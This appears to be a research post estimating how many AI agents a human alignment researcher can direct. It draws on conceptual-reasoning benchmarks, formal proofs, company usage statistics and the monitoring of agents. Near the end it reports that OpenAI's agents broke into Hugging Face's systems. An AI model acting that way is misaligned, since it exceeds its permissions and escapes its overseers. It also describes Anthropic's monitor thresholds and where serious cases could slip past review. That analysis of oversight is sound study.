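Both questions called for experiments, so the study is only indirect evidence about purely conceptual work. It is better evidence about choosing directions, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) is consistent with it. According to the report, when progress is easy to verify, agents at AI companies finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they are significantly weaker at strategic judgment.

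### Tests of conceptual argument

To measure how well models judge arguments, Cooper and colleagues collected short texts that defend a position, along with critiques of each text, and had experts rate the critiques. This avoids asking models for verdicts on disputed questions. People who disagree about free will, for example, may still agree that a particular objection to it misses the point.

One of the texts contains an argument that facts alone can establish what someone ought to do. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. A better critique is that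 the second premise already implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this one 0.95 or higher. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9 and called it excellent. A lead who was skimming might well have agreed, which is why it is hard to save reading time in this kind of work.

Expert ratings are imperfect too. In one test, four to six people independently rated the same 52 critiques, then discussed them for seven to eight hours, after which large disagreements remained on only three. On a measure of average error, the raters' first ratings were 0.08 to 0.13 from the final average, while GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. The measure favours the raters because they produced the final average. They also agreed closely on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. A lead may therefore get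 more reliable results by asking agents for the best objections to a proposal than by asking whether the proposal is right.

Models have improved since then. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | agreement with expert ratings of 1,461 critiques | 60% | 85 |
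| ACCoRD | logical consistency of a model's stated beliefs and preferences | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | 407 questions in decision theory | 20% | 100 |

According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Its ceiling is 85 rather than 100 because the expert ratings are noisy. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027.

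Claude Fable 5 scores 98% on DTBench, so the benchmark is already close to its ceiling. Epoch AI notes that the 407 questions behind this score have objectively correct answers, although much of decision theory is still disputed. Another 130 questions ask which decisions a model favours in disputed cases, and they don't count towards the index. So even a contested field contains many questions that a lead can check, if somebody separates them from the rest.

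The index tests whether models recognise good arguments about positions somebody else has chosen, and it doesn't yet score the arguments they write. It therefore doesn't show whether a model can do conceptual research. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the LMCA critiques, so a model could also score well by sharing her blind spots. Still, a model that approaches expert agreement would be useful for screening agents' ideas, and current models may be good enough for a first pass.

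### Which claims could be formalised

Some theory becomes easy to check once somebody has stated it precisely. Programs such as Lean verify every step of a formal proof, so a lead doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it and only has to read the theorem and the definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with machine-checked proofs, and said that the results without them could contain errors.

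The difficult part of alignment is getting the definitions right. Suppose a lead defines deception as stating something to which the model internally assigns a probability below 50%. An agent might prove that, under certain assumptions, a training method removes all such statements. Even if the proof is correct, the trained model could still mislead people by selectively mentioning true things. The theorem would also be useless if nobody could measure the model's internal probabilities.

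The table takes questions from Africa's examples of conceptual work and adds a claim about debate. The division into what can and can't be checked is a rough judgment.

| Question or claim | What a proof or experiment could settle | What the lead still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| An honest agent can always win a debate under certain rules | whether this follows from the assumptions about the human judge | whether real judges fit the assumptions |
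| Is a "persona" a stable pattern of behaviour, a hidden factor or a cluster of internal activity? | which account better predicts what happens when researchers alter the model | which predictions matter for safety |
| What does it mean for one model to align its successor? | whether a procedure written as pseudocode meets a given specification | whether the specification describes what people want |
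| What must a safety case for scheming show? | whether the conclusion follows from the premises | whether the premises are true, and whether a threat is missing |
| Which research direction deserves funding? | very little | nearly everything |

Africa's 18-month forecast for formalisation runs until about September 2027. Until then, he expected AI to roughly double a researcher's output by serving as a sparring partner, but not to bring a step change. In three of the five research agendas he considered, the researchers explicitly said they hadn't found the right precise questions. He also expected AI's work on mathematics and theoretical computer science to lag 6 to 12 months behind its empirical work, but OpenAI's manuscripts suggest that this second forecast was too cautious. The main forecast has held up better, because a proof checker can't tell whether a definition captures the right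 concern. But rising scores on conceptual argument are a reason to be less confident in it.

Even if AI doubles a lead's output, the span barely widens, because the lead's own time still takes up most of each task, as in the earlier example of a conceptual memo.

### Whether researchers and agents "stack"

Some people in the field think alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers wouldn't finish in anything like a quarter of the time. On this view, researchers who can lead each follow their own intuitions in a different direction, and helpers can roughly double each one's speed. If every direction took 30 years to work out, starting more of them wouldn't bring a solution any sooner.

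The directions probably won't all take equally long, though. Suppose each takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One direction then takes 30 years on average, and the shortest of n independent directions takes

10 + 40/(n + 1)

years. That is 18 years for four directions and 14 for nine. More directions help, although the returns fall quickly and somebody has to recognise the direction that has worked.

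Agents may stack worse than people in this respect, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. The agents in Anthropic's April study soon settled on a few approaches unless they started in different places. If nine agents follow only two directions between them, the average in the example is about 23 years. Within one direction, agents may stack better than people, since an agent will usually take up whatever approach the lead suggests. Neither effect seems to have been measured for conceptual work. The claim about people rests mainly on personal experience in a small, young field, so it is only a weak reason to expect that more agents won't help.

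### Spans for generating ideas and for judging them

Conceptual work is the least routine kind of alignment research, because each question needs its own approach. Generating ideas can be split among agents, since they can work on different ideas without knowing about one another. Judging ideas is harder to split, and an overall safety assessment can hardly be split at all, because it depends as much on what the pieces of evidence have in common as on each piece. Conceptual work can barely be checked, except where somebody can turn a claim into a proof or an experiment.

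The working times in the table are guesses, apart from the reading time for new ideas. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so the assumed time for deciding whether an idea deserves more attention is 10 minutes.

| Minutes per task | Generate an idea | Judge an idea in depth | Prove a formal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent works alone (T) | 120 | 120 | 480 |
| Brief | 3 | 15 | 30 |
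| Reading | 10 | 60 | 30 |
| Discussion with colleagues and follow-up | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Human time (h) | 13 | 120 | 60 |
| Fan-out (N) | 10 | 2 | 9 |

The lead spends an hour writing one brief for 20 ideas and discards the bad ideas without repairing them. When an idea is judged in depth, the agent looks for objections and earlier work, and the lead decides how much they matter. For the proof, the lead writes the definitions and reads the final statement, and a program checks the rest.

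A lead who spends 13 minutes screening each of 20 ideas and 120 minutes judging each of the best two needs 500 minutes, or about a working day. If a reviewing agent first discarded three quarters of the ideas, h for generating an idea would fall to 5.5 minutes and N would rise to 23. The agent might discard the best idea, so the lead should read a few of the rejected ones.

Suppose an agent needs 480 minutes to collect the evidence and draft an overall safety assessment. The lead then spends five working days reading the main results, tracing their shared assumptions and reaching a verdict, so h = 2,400 and N is 1.2. A company needs one sound assessment of each model, so more agents writing drafts would add little. Ten agents could instead each criticize the draft from a different angle, for instance by looking for a blind spot that several tests share. At 15 minutes per report, reading their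 objections would add two and a half hours to the lead's five days.

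## How many agents researchers run now, and on which tasks they succeed

Most of the spans calculated so far rely on guessed working times. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how their own researchers use agents, and these figures provide a rough check.

### What agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) sorts research tasks by how long a person would need for them. Between March and October, the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

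Agents' success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. The table combines OpenAI's rates for training runs and inference code with figures from two press accounts of the same report. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, adds technical questions and environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds three broader categories, which may overlap with the others.

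| Task | Finished without help | Closest alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | watching a sweep |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | none in particular |
| Communication | 69% | writing up results |
| Analysis | 58% | interpreting a replication |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | preparing any large experiment |
| Launching training runs | 35% | starting a sweep |
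| Building environments to train or evaluate models | 29% | building evaluations |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% | none in particular |

The 35% success rate for launching training runs counts against the claim that sweeps are the easiest work to delegate. If 65% of the sweeps in the earlier example failed and the lead repaired each one, the span would fall from 167 agents to 24. A sweep probably succeeds more often than this because it starts the same script many times, so once one run works, the rest follow the same steps. A researcher at OpenAI may instead be asking for a run with new code or on different hardware. This explanation is a guess, but it suggests that a lead should watch the first run of a sweep closely.

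The task lengths estimate how long a person would take, not how long an agent runs. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is already adjusted upward for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. These figures may still be compatible with the sweep estimate, which assumes an agent that works alone for eight hours and rarely fails, because that agent spends most of its time waiting for models to train and its work might take a person only minutes. An agent that debugs unfamiliar code for eight hours is much more likely to fail.

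OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). For example, if researchers delegate only two kinds of task, and agents consistently succeed at 79% of one and 25% of the other, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% when the easier kind grows from a fifth of the tasks to half. The overall rate can also understate improvement if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder work.

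OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) of 6 September, an earlier report with the same main title, describes how the company measured success at that point. An AI classifier judged the sessions for which it could find a true outcome, and OpenAI left the uncertain ones out of its charts. This probably removes a lot of fuzzy work, so high success rates are weak evidence of how well agents do on tasks where people would disagree about what counts as success.

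### Peak spans and average spans

According to iXBT, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than 10% ran at least 16. Each person probably supervised fewer agents than these figures suggest. In September, OpenAI said it counted each user's daily peak and included subagents, which are agents started by other agents. If a researcher starts two agents and each starts seven subagents, the count is 16, but the researcher may read only two reports. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

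Total running time gives a better idea of the average number of agents running at once, which is lower than the peaks. In October, the average researcher used 5.7 eight-hour agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, Infobae reports. That is about 46 agent-hours, or an average of 1.9 agents running at once if the work is spread over 24 hours and 5.7 if it all happens in one eight-hour day.

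At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The kind of work may explain part of this gap, as it did for the supervisors Woodward studied, but heavy users may also choose more expensive models or let agents run longer. Using $23,000 every working day would cost nearly $6 million a year at list prices, so money could limit how many agents a researcher runs before attention does.

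Higher success rates alone don't increase the span much. Suppose an agent works for an hour on a task, and the lead needs 10 minutes to brief it, 10 to read the result and 30 to repair a failure. The fan-out formula gives a span of 2.4 agents with March's success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks and 2.7 with October's. Even if no task failed, the span would be 4, because the lead would still have to write the brief and read the result. For a span of 16 with no failures, each agent would have to work alone for five hours. So the researchers who reach 16 probably have long-running jobs, briefs that many agents share, subagents, or results that they don't read closely.

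Long tasks also need human attention while they run. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report involved at least one human intervention. Tasks completed with human help counted as successes in that report, whereas the 35% in November includes only tasks that agents finished alone.

### What it means that Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate its research and development on a scale that Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task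 from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5 it would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so about two thirds was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely.

The levels describe how much of one task people hand over, not how many tasks one person can hand over at once. Claude would count as leading if it wrote a whole conceptual memo from one prompt, but the human lead might then need two hours to judge it. The 26% isn't a success rate, so it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's 46%.

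Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. This is a company total, which would average 30 agents per person if 1,000 people directed them and 10 if 3,000 did.

Engineers at Anthropic can now produce code faster than people can review it, so human review limits the pace of work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the overall gain. If writing code took 60% of a project and review took 40%, writing ten times faster would make the whole project about 2.2 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only 2.5 times faster.

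METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff told METR research advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous AI contributions, which agrees with the index. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. So agents can apparently speed up research a great deal while people direct most of them closely. In informal polls, staff estimated their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's.

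METR is independent, but outsiders can't check much of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An outside reading of the same data can still be useful. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

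### Judgment, quality and whose ideas mattered

For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the main ideas, which models helped implement. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, researchers working on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one of them credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

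These recollections fit the low rating for conceptual work quite well, though people may forget which suggestions came from an agent. Codex contributed through conversation, which takes the researcher's full attention and so adds little to the number of agents one person can direct. In September, OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced. That is weaker evidence, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out.

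Some researchers thought that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correction. A lead who reads only a sample of the reports will therefore miss many of these mistakes.

One pre-training researcher told OpenAI that they were better than the agents at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but weren't at all confident that this would remain true for long. An Anthropic study reported by The Decoder also suggests that the human advantage may not last. The company examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a detour, and asked models for the next step. Claude Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the person had taken 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 six months earlier. The 13-point rise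 between models is more informative than the 64% itself, which doesn't show that the model has better judgment than its users, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong.

In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep their agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the answers don't show which tasks make the agents valuable.

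### Checking results and checking conduct

A lead can check an agent's result by rerunning the experiment on held-out data, but checking its conduct means finding out how it got the result, including which systems it used and whether it stayed within its permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Checking the agents' answers would not have revealed this, because a correct answer can look the same whether or not an agent broke in to get it.

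Logs record what the agents do, but reading them takes time. If the lead in the sweep example spent five minutes on each agent's log, the number of agents the lead could direct would fall from 167 to 62. Directing the larger numbers of agents therefore depends on another person or program monitoring them.

Anthropic monitors agents mostly with programs. According to Mint, an online monitor checks every action by an agent on the company's platform before it takes effect. In August, this monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

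A low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many violations. Anthropic could find out which by having some agents deliberately break rules in a safe environment and counting how many each stage catches. A serious case that the automated review ranks below the top 50 would probably never reach a person.

### Where practice fits the ratings

Most of the work behind these figures isn't alignment research, so they apply to alignment research only by analogy. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj notes the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. At OpenAI, the documented workweeks on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September,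 but safety remains one area among several.

Evaluation building fits best, because without help agents finish only 29% of the environments they build, and a new evaluation had an estimated span of 1.5. But the estimate is low mainly because the lead has to define what the evaluation measures. It's also unclear from the 29% whether agents struggled with the design or the code. If it was mostly the code, better models may soon fix the problem.

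Searches for training methods had estimated spans of 5 to 17. The AAR studies used teams of 5 to 12 agents, about as many as OpenAI's heavier users run.

In October 2026, OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research ran thousands of agents in parallel on data from millions of brain cells, according to OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. The data are easy to divide, like the features of a model, and scientists can test the leads the agents find before relying on them. This supports the claim that surveys can be split into separate tasks, but it doesn't show that one person could direct thousands of agents, because three organisations did the work together.

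The estimated spans of more than 100 agents for sweeps and feature labelling are far above what most researchers at OpenAI run. One reason may be that people divide their days among many kinds of work, few of which need hundreds of agents. Another is that one agent can run an entire sweep by starting a script that trains 150 models, which would appear in the data as a single agent. The observed spans therefore neither confirm nor refute the estimates.

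Inference code shows the clearest mismatch between whether work can be checked and whether agents can do it. Tests can catch many errors in code, but agents finish only 25% of these tasks alone. In a search for training methods, the lead can discard a failed attempt and wait for a better one. When a company needs a particular piece of code to work, somebody has to fix it, which takes human time even if a test found the failure immediately.

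Laboratories would have to measure supervision directly to see whether it keeps up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on oversight. For a lead, the most useful metrics would be the minutes of human attention per finished task, for each kind of work, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Neither can be worked out from the number of agents running.
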